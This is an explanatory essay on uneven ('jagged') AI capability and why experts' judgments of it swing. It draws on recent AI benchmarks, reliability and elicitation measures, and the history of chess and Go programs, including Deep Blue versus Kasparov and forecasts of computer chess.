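# Why expert judgments of uneven AI capability swing between awe and dismissal

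## What is uneven AI capability, and what counts as a swing in judgment?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has an uneven, or jagged, capability profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from people's. Such a system may do work that most specialists can't, then fail at something a child finds easy. Computers have been uneven in this way since the first programs that solved algebra problems and played draughts, but the issue became pressing for a wider public once language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could converse about almost anything. Unevenness makes these systems hard to judge, because experts may think highly of AI as a whole after a striking success and dismiss it after a foolish error. Whether the same experts do both, and how often, is harder to establish than the public argument suggests.

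Two phrases for uneven AI capability recur in the literature. The "jagged frontier" is the irregular boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it does badly. How hard a task is for people does not reliably predict which side it falls on. Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized the phrase in 2023 with an experiment on management consultants. "Jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).

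### Uneven compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too, and many good accountants cannot draw. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore compare a system with a population instead of with any one person. They call the system smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as the population's. A system that trailed or led people by the same margin on every task would be smooth. The population can be ordinary adults or specialists, and the choice affects the result, since a program that writes better code than most adults may look mediocre beside professional programmers. They also condense the comparison into a single number, the jaggedness index.

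By this definition, a pocket calculator is about as jagged as a device can be. It multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than anyone alive, but it only does arithmetic. Nobody infers from this skill that it could draft a will, because its keys accept only digits and operations. Its limits also stay fixed, so a sum that worked yesterday works today.

A chatbot lacks both safeguards. It accepts any request a user can type, and it usually replies in the same assured prose whether the answer is right or wrong. A person's fluent, well-informed answer about contract law is decent evidence of general education and some common sense, because these tend to come together in people, but they may not in a language model. Users also can't easily find the limits of a model's abilities by trial and error. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the imperfections of these systems as "local"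 and "opaque", meaning that a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a success into a failure, and users have trouble predicting which change will do so. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system do very well on some tasks may overestimate how well it does on its weakest ones. Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake and judge the whole system by one silly answer.

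The best-known generalisation about which tasks are easy or hard for AI predates language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: engineers could fairly easily get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but found it difficult or impossible to reproduce the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had an immense time to refine seeing and moving, so people do them well and without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is a recent acquisition that feels hard because human brains are not very good at it. The research group Epoch AI, which gives a version of this account, adds that some tasks are easy for models and impossible for people, such as reading 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answering complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. In *Fact checking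 Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the whole idea, arguing that nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth their time. This objection is serious because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little comment, so people would remember the surprising combinations disproportionately. The paradox is probably best used as a warning against inferring what is hard for machines from what is hard for people, not as a forecast of what AI will do next.

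### One model, late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how far apart the extremes can still be. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in research-level mathematics. By then, the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems.

In October, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested the same model on 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The questions require no special knowledge. One is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a clip stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, came first among 25 models with 53.6%. One question it got wrong was whether two more white books would fit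 on the library shelves in a photograph. The existing gaps had enough room for them. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.

Ambiguous questions are unlikely to explain a gap of almost forty points. Reviewers in three successive rounds had to agree on each answer, and they threw out nearly 85% of the 3,466 questions that annotators first wrote. The marking is strict, since an answer missing any required element counts as wrong, but the human participants answered in the same free form. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was getting a good deal out of them, though much less than people do.

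### Peak, reliability and elicitation

An observer who saw only the bookshelf answer could not tell whether the task is beyond the model, the model usually gets such questions right but failed this time, or the testers set up the test poorly.

The peak is the best a system can do, and the floor is the worst it does on tasks it should handle. The standard for what it should handle comes from outside the system and is usually a human one, so miscounting four coffee mugs is evidence about the floor, but failing a research problem is not. Most well-known benchmarks test abilities near the peak, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents one built to find the floor.

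Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task. Language models normally involve some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a system solves a certain problem nine times in ten, and its tries are independent. Over four tries, it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, but all four times with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A mathematician who can check four attempted proofs and keep a good one can accurately call this system almost perfect, while a clerk who needs four correct invoices in a row can accurately call it unreliable, because at least one will be wrong about a third of the time.

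An average score can hide whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as separate from raw capability and divides it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause. To measure consistency in outcomes, the paper computes (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate on that task, and averages the results. Imagine two systems that both score 50% on a ten-task test. One always solves the same five tasks and always fails the other five, so every *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other solves each task half the time, so every *p* is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. A user can learn to work with the first system by keeping it away from the five tasks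 it fails, but can't avoid the second system's failures this way. A system that always fails every task also has a consistency of 1, so the measure needs to be read alongside the success rate.

In *VIALS-AA* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models 161 tasks in interpreting scientific images and ran each task three times. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on all three runs for 103 tasks. Models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once differed widely in how often they repeated the success.

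Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to draw out what a system can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute worries mainly about underestimating dangerous abilities, and it cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

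ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how large the effect can be. A harness, meaning the software that connects a model to a test, passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's moves. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to that harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When its reasoning was kept and long records were summarised instead of cut, the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but a later test by the benchmark's organisers also found that a model scored higher when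 its reasoning was kept. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserves its reasoning. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% with the standard harness.

Which score is the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. Testing models with the same plain harness makes it easier to compare them and see their weaknesses, while a maker's own settings are closer to what customers use. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, finds differing settings acceptable provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The difference can mislead anyone following experts' opinions, because a score can triple between two headlines without any change in the model.

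The bookshelf error passes these checks fairly well. Three identical wrong answers make bad luck an unlikely explanation. Guo and colleagues also let models manipulate the images with tools, which narrowed the gap between models and people but didn't close it. Better elicitation might narrow it further, but most of the gap looks like a real weakness of autumn 2026 models.

The Elo rating in chess measures playing strength from game results, averaging over a player's good and bad days. Only differences between ratings matter. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. A player who does better than expected gains rating points.

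### Whose judgment, and what counts as a swing

Three groups have a claim to expertise on AI, and they see different parts of it. Chess masters and mathematicians can tell a deep move or proof from a routine one, but they may not know how many failed attempts came before the one they were shown. Programmers and AI researchers understand settings and training but can easily misjudge how hard the task is. Professionals who use AI in their jobs learn a lot about its reliability on ordinary work, though within a narrow range. Their standard can be demanding in ways that benchmarks are not. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Some people belong to more than one group, but when a mathematician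 and a programmer disagree about a system, they may be looking at different evidence.

A swing is a large change in an overall judgment of AI followed by a large change in the opposite direction, so a single revision doesn't count. A swing is not necessarily a mistake, because AI systems change, and a person who was rightly unimpressed in January may be right to be impressed in June. The word covers three kinds of event, and each needs its own evidence.

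One kind of swing is a reversal by an individual expert. Showing it takes at least three dated statements by the same person on the same question: the original view, the changed view, and the change back. Later recollection is a poor substitute because people who have changed their minds tend to misremember what they used to think. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave unusually good evidence of a change in one direction on 12 August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime and that such expectations now had to be revised. He dated his assessment because he expected it to go out of date. In the same post, he judged that language models were still not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. The post shows a considered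 upward revision but no change back, so it is not evidence of a swing.

An expert can praise one result without changing their overall judgment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive" on the day of its release and accepted reports of a real advance. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also denied that its ARC-AGI result proved human-like general intelligence, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Someone who quoted only the praise could wrongly report that he had changed his mind about language models.

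The average opinion of a group can also move up and then back down. To show this, a researcher has to ask comparable samples of experts the same question on at least three occasions. Even then, the average is a poor guide to how individuals changed their views. If five experts raise their estimate of some outcome from 20% to 80% while five others drop from 80% to 20%, the average stays at 50% although all ten have reversed themselves. Conversely, a modest shift in everyone's view can move the average noticeably without anyone changing sides. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a panel, in which the same people answer each time.

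Finally, the public may be hearing from different experts. If reporters called enthusiasts after every triumph and sceptics after every blunder, expert opinion would appear to swing even if no expert changed their mind. Access can skew the selection further; Marcus complained that enthusiasts had been able to try GPT-6 Astra before its release and sceptics had not. To detect this sort of swing, a researcher would count who speaks or is quoted in each period and compare each person's statements with their earlier ones. A change in the public mood is compatible with all three events, so it does not by itself show that any individual changed their mind.

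## How did single moves mislead chess experts about computers?

Chess is a good place to study how experts interpret a machine's successes and failures, because players record every move and anyone can check years later whether a baffling one was good or bad. Two moves led to opposite mistakes. In Toronto in 1977, a program gave away a rook for no apparent reason and observers blamed a bug, but the program had calculated correctly. In New York in 1997, a bug caused the computer Deep Blue to make a bad move, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, reportedly took it for a sign of very deep calculation.

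Both programs chose their moves by search. Such a program tries its possible moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on, down to a certain depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). At the end of each line, an evaluation function scores the position. The score depends mostly on the pieces left on the board (by convention a pawn is worth 1, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), with adjustments for factors such as an exposed king. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its own best move, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. It relies on the evaluation function alone for anything beyond the last ply. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported that the best programs then could outplay their own programmers in complicated tactical fights but were weak at judging positions.

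### A sound move taken for a bug

The game in Toronto was played on 7 August 1977, in the first round of the second World Computer Chess Championship. Kaissa, a Soviet program and the reigning champion, played Black against Duchess, from Duke University. On move 34 Duchess put its queen on a8, in the corner, attacking Black's king along the edge of the board. The king could have moved to g7, but Kaissa instead moved a rook to e8 (written 34...Re8), between the queen and the king, where the queen could take it without loss. According to the game score in Chess Programming Wiki's *WCCC 1977*, Duchess took the rook and won after 48 moves.

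None of the spectators saw the point of the move. The visitors to the championship included Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was writing a chess program, so hostility to machines doesn't explain this. Two weeks later, Sports Illustrated reported that the Soviet team had reprogrammed Kaissa shortly before the tournament and had lost the game because of an undiscovered bug. The following January, BYTE magazine mentioned the bug in the title of its report.

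Kaissa's programmers found that the program had given up its rook to avoid checkmate. When they entered the natural move, 34...Kg7, the program gave 35.Qf8+ as White's reply. This move puts White's queen next to the black king, which has to take it. White's bishop then gives check from h6 and the rook gives check from c8, with checkmate two moves later.

The rook move did not save the game. A person who had spotted the mate might well have played 34...Kg7 anyway, hoping the opponent had missed it. Kaissa's search did not account for that possibility, because it assumed that Duchess would find any reply Kaissa could find. Sports Illustrated did not say which move it blamed on the bug, so a real bug may have affected another move, but the rook move can be explained without one.

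In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, described how strong players miss such moves. He compared human judgment to a set of censors that strike out senseless moves before a player spends any time on them. The censors almost always work, but they occasionally reject a move they shouldn't. They would probably strike out a queen sacrifice on f8, and to a player who doesn't consider that sacrifice, 34...Kg7 looks safe and 34...Re8 looks mad.

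Campbell's own team made the same mistake when preparing Deep Blue. When a move upset them, they would assume a bug, then find after a long investigation that any other move lost or seriously worsened the position. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster IBM hired to test the program, sent daily notes about suspicious moves, and Campbell recalled that Benjamin was sometimes wrong. By the end, Campbell said, a strange move was almost always a good one, at least in a program they had debugged. The engineers could assume this because they knew the program, but a spectator in Toronto had no such knowledge of Kaissa and so had less reason to trust a strange move.

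Masters could be wrong even in positions with only four pieces on the board. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Donald Michie's account of a 1977 meeting in Toronto, where Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Michie wrote that chess masters "were left grasping air" when they tried to win with the queen. The program defended in ways they found bizarre, such as moving its rook away from its king, which between human players usually looks like an error that the other side can punish.

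Some experts made broader judgments on equally little evidence. Shelby Lyman, who had commented on the Fischer–Spassky match for television, told Sports Illustrated that the first computer he saw, at a Massachusetts tournament in 1972, reached an endgame and lost. He went around telling people how stupid it was. By 1977 he was impressed. Programs had improved a good deal in those five years, so he may have been right both times, but he had based his first judgment on a single game.

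### "A new kind of intelligence"

Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. In the first game, which he lost, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could take it at once. Writing in Time after the match, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but taking it would break up his own pawns and leave his king somewhat exposed. A grandmaster offers such a pawn on general judgment, expecting the damage to matter later. Kasparov had played many computers and believed that they evaluated positions mainly by material and could not judge the long-term effects of a changed pawn structure. He could think of no mechanical reason for the move, so he sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

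Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it recovered the pawn, so in its calculation the move sacrificed nothing. This reassured him, but it also left him with a question he said he had no time to answer during the match, which was whether a move is intelligent if a machine plays it for quite different reasons than a person would.

Observers of that game also made the opposite mistake. According to Time's *Kasparov*, a report on the match, expert commentators called one of Deep Blue's later moves "insane", although it was exactly right. Kasparov was attacking the machine's king, which would have worried a human player. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the IBM team explained that the computer examined every possible move to a depth of 12 plies and some lines further, so it could establish that his attack would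 arrive one step too late. The pawn offer that had looked like intuition also came from calculation.

His reassurance was well founded for the 1996 machine. In the remaining five games he avoided giving it anything concrete to calculate, and it played without a clear plan. At one point he slightly changed the order of familiar opening moves, and Deep Blue failed to match the position to its stored openings and could not find a good plan. He won three of the five games and drew two. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy, an international master, recalled using a similar method to beat the program Chess 4.7 in 1978, choosing plans too long for it to follow. In the fourth game he tried sharp tactical play instead, and he said the program "just killed me".

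Kasparov concluded that he had seen signs of intelligence, of "an inefficient, inflexible kind", and that he had a few years left. He described both his first alarm and his later calm in this one essay, which he wrote after he had won the match, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought during the first game than a remark from that evening would be.

### The rook move at the end of game 1

Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who covered the match, recalled in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that everyone then seemed to be predicting a rout. Deep Blue had made a few of the "computer" moves that commentators enjoyed mocking. Benjamin was disappointed, since he knew from testing that it could play much better. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue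 could have drawn the game.

That game ended oddly. Kasparov had two pawns side by side near the far edge of the board, where a pawn becomes a queen. On its 44th move, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1, where it did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them, and the IBM team resigned.

The explanation comes from Campbell, who is a good source for it because he helped design the machine. He told the statistician Nate Silver, for Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that the program had run into a bug and fallen back on a random move. The engineers thought they had already fixed the bug, according to NBC News' *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*. Campbell repeated the account to Foo on the radio in 2014, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and at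 the last second it switched to a different and very bad one.

Kasparov's interpretation of the move is much less certain. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, gives a popular version in which he spent the evening analysing it with his own chess computer. In this version, he decided that Deep Blue was trying to tempt him into a long losing sequence, and so took an apparent blunder as a sign of how far ahead the machine could calculate. Campbell told Foo only that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move. He suggested that Kasparov overestimated the machine from then on and so missed a draw in the second game, but said he didn't know whether this theory was true. MacSurfer quotes him, from Silver's book, as saying that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue".

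Kasparov denied it. His aide Mig Greengard, speaking with his permission, told Foo that Kasparov considered the idea ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. The reports from 1997 fit the denial fairly well. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after the game, and say that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. He might still have puzzled over the move that night, and after losing a famous match he had reasons to play down any confusion. But the claim that a random move won the match for IBM rests on a colleague's guess about Kasparov's state of mind.

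Press accounts have made the story of the bug look stronger by attaching other evidence to it. In a 2012 Wired article, Klint Finley placed the bug "either at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second" and illustrated it with a remark that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had made to the magazine in 2001. Seirawan had praised "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", which he said removed any hint of counterplay and rattled Kasparov. He is very unlikely to have meant the rook move, because Deep Blue was about to lose when it played it. His description fits 37.Be4 in game 2, when the machine passed up a chance to win pawns and shut down Kasparov's counterplay instead. A later article in Time also suggests that the surprising move behind Kasparov's suspicion of cheating may have been a glitch. But Deep Blue's operators could see it working on 37.Be4 for about a quarter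 of an hour, and the move was not random.

### A bishop move and a missed draw

In game 2, Deep Blue played White and slowly squeezed Kasparov's position. At move 37 it could have won material by moving its queen to b6. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says most programs would have taken a pawn this way. Deep Blue instead put a bishop on e4, directly in front of Black's central pawn, which left Kasparov with almost no useful moves. Benjamin said afterwards that the audience had seen a beautiful game of chess, as opposed to computer chess. Schaeffer and Plaat thought few people shown the moves would have guessed White was a machine.

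Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Within hours, people analysing the game on the internet found that he could apparently have drawn by letting White take a bishop and moving his queen to e3, where it could keep checking the white king indefinitely. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the final position only "possibly drawn". His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed it.

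In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, published in Time about two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that he had resigned because he trusted the machine's calculations and assumed that it would not overlook such a resource. Greengard gave Foo a similar account. He said Kasparov had set a trap that computers always fell for, and when this one avoided it with a very strong move, Kasparov gave it the benefit of the doubt from then on. Against a human opponent, he would have tried the checks in case the other player had miscalculated. The grandmaster Keene (1997) likewise wrote that month, in *How Kasparov lost*, that Kasparov had defeated himself by letting the machine's calculating power awe him.

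After game 3, Kasparov drew a different conclusion from the same facts and suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. He said publicly that he knew how computers played, and he could not see how one that found 37.Be4, a move he thought only the best players in the world could find, could then miss an "easy" draw. Greengard asked Foo how anything could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

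When Kasparov resigned, he reasoned that a player good enough to find 37.Be4 would not have missed the draw. He later based his accusation on the reverse argument, that a player who missed the draw was not good enough to find 37.Be4. Both arguments assume that the two abilities go together, as they normally do in people. A person who declines to win pawns in order to prevent counterplay understands a great deal about chess, and can normally also spot a series of checks that saves the game. The spectators in Toronto had relied on the same assumption, because a person who leaves a rook to be taken usually understands very little about chess. In each case, the experts judged the move by what a person who played it would know or not know.

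Finding the bishop move and finding the draw differed mainly in how deep the program had to search. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on its 37th move instead of the usual three. It first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went on, because Kasparov would get good play for the material he lost. The bishop move kept White's gains without that drawback. The search was deep enough to find all this, but the drawing line was a few plies beyond it.

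Those few plies were expensive. IBM gave the machine's speed as about 200 million positions a second, which comes to 36 billion positions in three minutes and 180 billion in 15. Each extra ply multiplies the work. Suppose, for illustration, that it does so by five. Twelve extra minutes would then have bought one more ply, and three further plies would have taken 125 times as long again, or more than a day for a single move. A grandmaster may recognise a perpetual check at a glance from the exposed king and the open lines around it, without counting to the end. (Kasparov, as Schaeffer and Plaat point out, missed this one too.)

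Besides searching deeply, a program needs a way to tell that the position after the bishop move is better than the one with an extra pawn or two, and *Neural Networks for Chess* stresses that raw speed cannot make up for a poor evaluation function. Campbell estimated that the 1997 chips could recognise perhaps eight thousand patterns, up from a few thousand the year before, and he spent most of his time tuning the values attached to them. Schaeffer and Plaat, who knew how such programs worked, still marvelled at how well this one weighed material against position, but they thought it was a very good machine, while Kasparov thought such a machine was impossible.

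People suspected chess machines of hiding human players before computers existed. The Turk, a chess-playing automaton first shown in Vienna in 1770, turned out decades later to have a man inside. Levy recalled that in 1974, when Kaissa took part in the first computer championship by telephone from Moscow, a rival programmer, Hans Berliner, asked how anyone could know there was no grandmaster in the room. Levy had a British employee of the computer's manufacturer sit in and watch.

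IBM refused a rematch in 1997 and, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, held back Deep Blue's detailed logs until it had taken the machine out of service. This made Kasparov's suspicion of human help easier to understand than his argument for it. The best evidence against that argument came from other programs. In 1997 he wrote that no other program could evaluate the game 2 position correctly. By 2005, Campbell said, ordinary programs with enough time could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played, so those moves did not require a person.

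The match was level after five games. In the sixth, Kasparov played 7...h6, a known mistake that allows White to give up a knight for a strong attack. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. In a 2018 ChessBase article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Kasparov said he knew about the sacrifice but counted on the machine to decline it, since machines did not give up a piece for a pawn unless they could see a concrete result. Deep Blue took the pawn immediately because the move was in its opening library. Kasparov resigned on move 19 and lost the match by 3½ points to 2½. If his account is right, he reasoned well about what the program's search would choose but overlooked that the move might already be in its library.

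### From a Nobel Prize to an alarm clock

Kasparov's highest public praise for Deep Blue came in his essay of May 1997. He wrote that its refusal of a short-term gain in game 2 showed "a very human sense of danger" and could earn its makers a Nobel Prize. He also said it made almost none of the usual computer errors, although Schaeffer and Plaat had watched it play part of game 4 without a plan. The praise was not entirely straightforward, because he also called for a rematch and asked IBM to disclose how it had done the unthinkable. *Neural Networks for Chess* interprets the passage as another form of the cheating accusation, since readers told that no other program could find the move might suspect that a human chose it.

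By 2010 little of this was left. In an essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", though he added that losing to a ten-million-dollar alarm clock had not made him feel any better. He called it an impressive human achievement and said computers were bound to overtake people at chess eventually. By the time he wrote, a $50 home program could beat most grandmasters.

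Kasparov's distrust of IBM lasted longer than his awe of the machine. In a later interview with Chess.com, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he complained that IBM had replaced the guard beside his rest room with a Russian speaker who could follow his conversations with his assistant. He also argued that even an expert observer could do nothing if the machine crashed and then came back. He still called Deep Blue's parallel hardware "quite a masterpiece".

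*Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, August 2026) contains excerpts from an interview Kasparov gave to the Washington Post. Friedel had been on Kasparov's team in New York. In the interview, Kasparov gave his own version of Moravec's paradox, counting chess among the things that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and said that brute computing force ruled AI. In 1996, he could be persuaded by a single pawn move that he had met another mind. His general view is now far from that, though the excerpts contain no new verdict on Deep Blue's play.

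Kasparov's statements about Deep Blue are about the closest thing chess has to a documented swing in one person's judgment. In 1996 he thought its intelligence weird and inflexible, in 1997 he wrote of a revolution in computer science, and in 2010 he compared the machine to an alarm clock. IBM had rebuilt Deep Blue between the first two statements, so his opinion had some reason to rise. Deep Blue never played again after May 1997, so his opinion must have fallen because he learned more about how such machines worked, because other programs improved, or because he had grown calmer.

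### AlphaGo in Seoul

Go players went through a similar reversal within a few days in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 was on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally prefer the third or fourth. Commentators found the move very strange and wondered whether it was a mistake. It proved useful later in the game, and they came to call it beautiful and creative. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play had estimated the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from many games against itself, and its search selected the move despite that low probability.

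In game 4 Lee played a surprising move of his own, the 78th, wedging a stone between AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but that the program's estimate of its winning chances stayed near 70% until about move 87, when it dropped sharply. AlphaGo then made several moves that amateurs could see were pointless. The usual explanation is that it always chose the move it rated most likely to win, and once it was behind, the moves it rated highest were tricks that would work only if Lee missed an obvious reply. From a professional, such moves would have suggested panic or contempt. AlphaGo was choosing its moves by the same method that had produced move 37, and two days later it won the fifth game.

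## Did chess experts' forecasts do better than the ratings?

Chess players who judged computers by single moves often misjudged them, but they could also have used ratings. Programs played in tournaments and earned ratings from the late 1960s, so anyone could extend the trend in those ratings to estimate when computers would reach the world champion's. Experts forecast the same event from memory, theory and experience at the board. In the best comparison available, the median expert's forecast was as accurate as the trend line, but some individual experts did much worse.

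### A ten-year forecast and a ten-year bet

The most famous early forecast was not based on ratings. It appears in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, which is the text of a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. According to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* on AGIRecord, an online record of AI predictions, they expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They were about thirty years too early. They had no record of progress to extend, because programmers could not get a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a man who knew chess well recalled laughing at the prediction.

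Levy reacted similarly in 1968. At a party in Edinburgh, he beat John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, at chess, and McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that it wouldn't. Michie, their host, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Others joined later, and the total reached £1,250. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was so confident that he first offered to bet that it would happen within five years. Levy told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that he had thought McCarthy didn't realise how much there was in chess. A few weeks before the party, Levy had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s.

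In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win the bet even if it ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In August 1977 he told Sports Illustrated that he would need odds the next time. He won the bet in 1978 when he beat Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ points to 1½. Some accounts give the score as 4½ to 1½, but Levy recalled that they never played the sixth game. Afterwards he wrote that his opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" when he made the bet.

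So the chess player beat the AI researchers, but his win is little evidence of how well he understood the programs' progress. A bet with a fixed deadline pays the same whether the forecaster is right by one year or by fifty, and Levy had expected to be right by closer to fifty. He later adjusted his forecasts. In 1979 he made a new bet for only five years, which he won by beating Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, 4–0. Before playing Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in London in December 1989, he correctly predicted that he would lose 0–4. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* points out that he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, but he told the museum that the machine was stronger than he had been at his best.

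McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque in 1978. He said he didn't mind losing, because he had expected Levy to fall to an intelligent program and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, recalled that in 1970 grandmasters were "generally in denial", and some argued that good play needs intuition, which nobody could program. McCarthy and the grandmasters both expected that a program would need understanding to play well. Results from the 1970s onward suggested that this was wrong. Hsu and colleagues report that a program's rating rose almost in a straight line with the depth of its search, by about 200 points for each extra ply.

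### The curve and the survey

Forecasters in the early 1980s disagreed widely about when, or whether, a program would become world chess champion. At one computer tournament, the programmer Monroe Newborn predicted it would take five years, Thompson predicted more than twenty, and a few people said it would never happen. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote a successful program for home computers, predicted fifteen years. They were almost exactly right, but with guesses spread that widely, one was bound to be close. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

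Two exercises later in the decade provide a better test of opinion against measurement. In 1986 Levy extended the trend in programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it would reach the level of a world champion in 1994. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted the year a program would be able to defeat the human champion. Levy and Newborn published both results in *How Computers Play Chess* (1991). The figures here are second-hand, from Phelps (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a discussion on the Usenet group rec.games.chess in which a reader named Jay Whitley copied them from the book.

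The mean answer was 2005, leaving out everyone who said "never", which can't be averaged with a date. The median, or middle answer, can include them by counting "never" as later than any year. Whitley thought the median looked like 2000. Individual answers ranged from 1994, given by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Thought's chess chip, to David Cahlander's "never". Levy said 2014.

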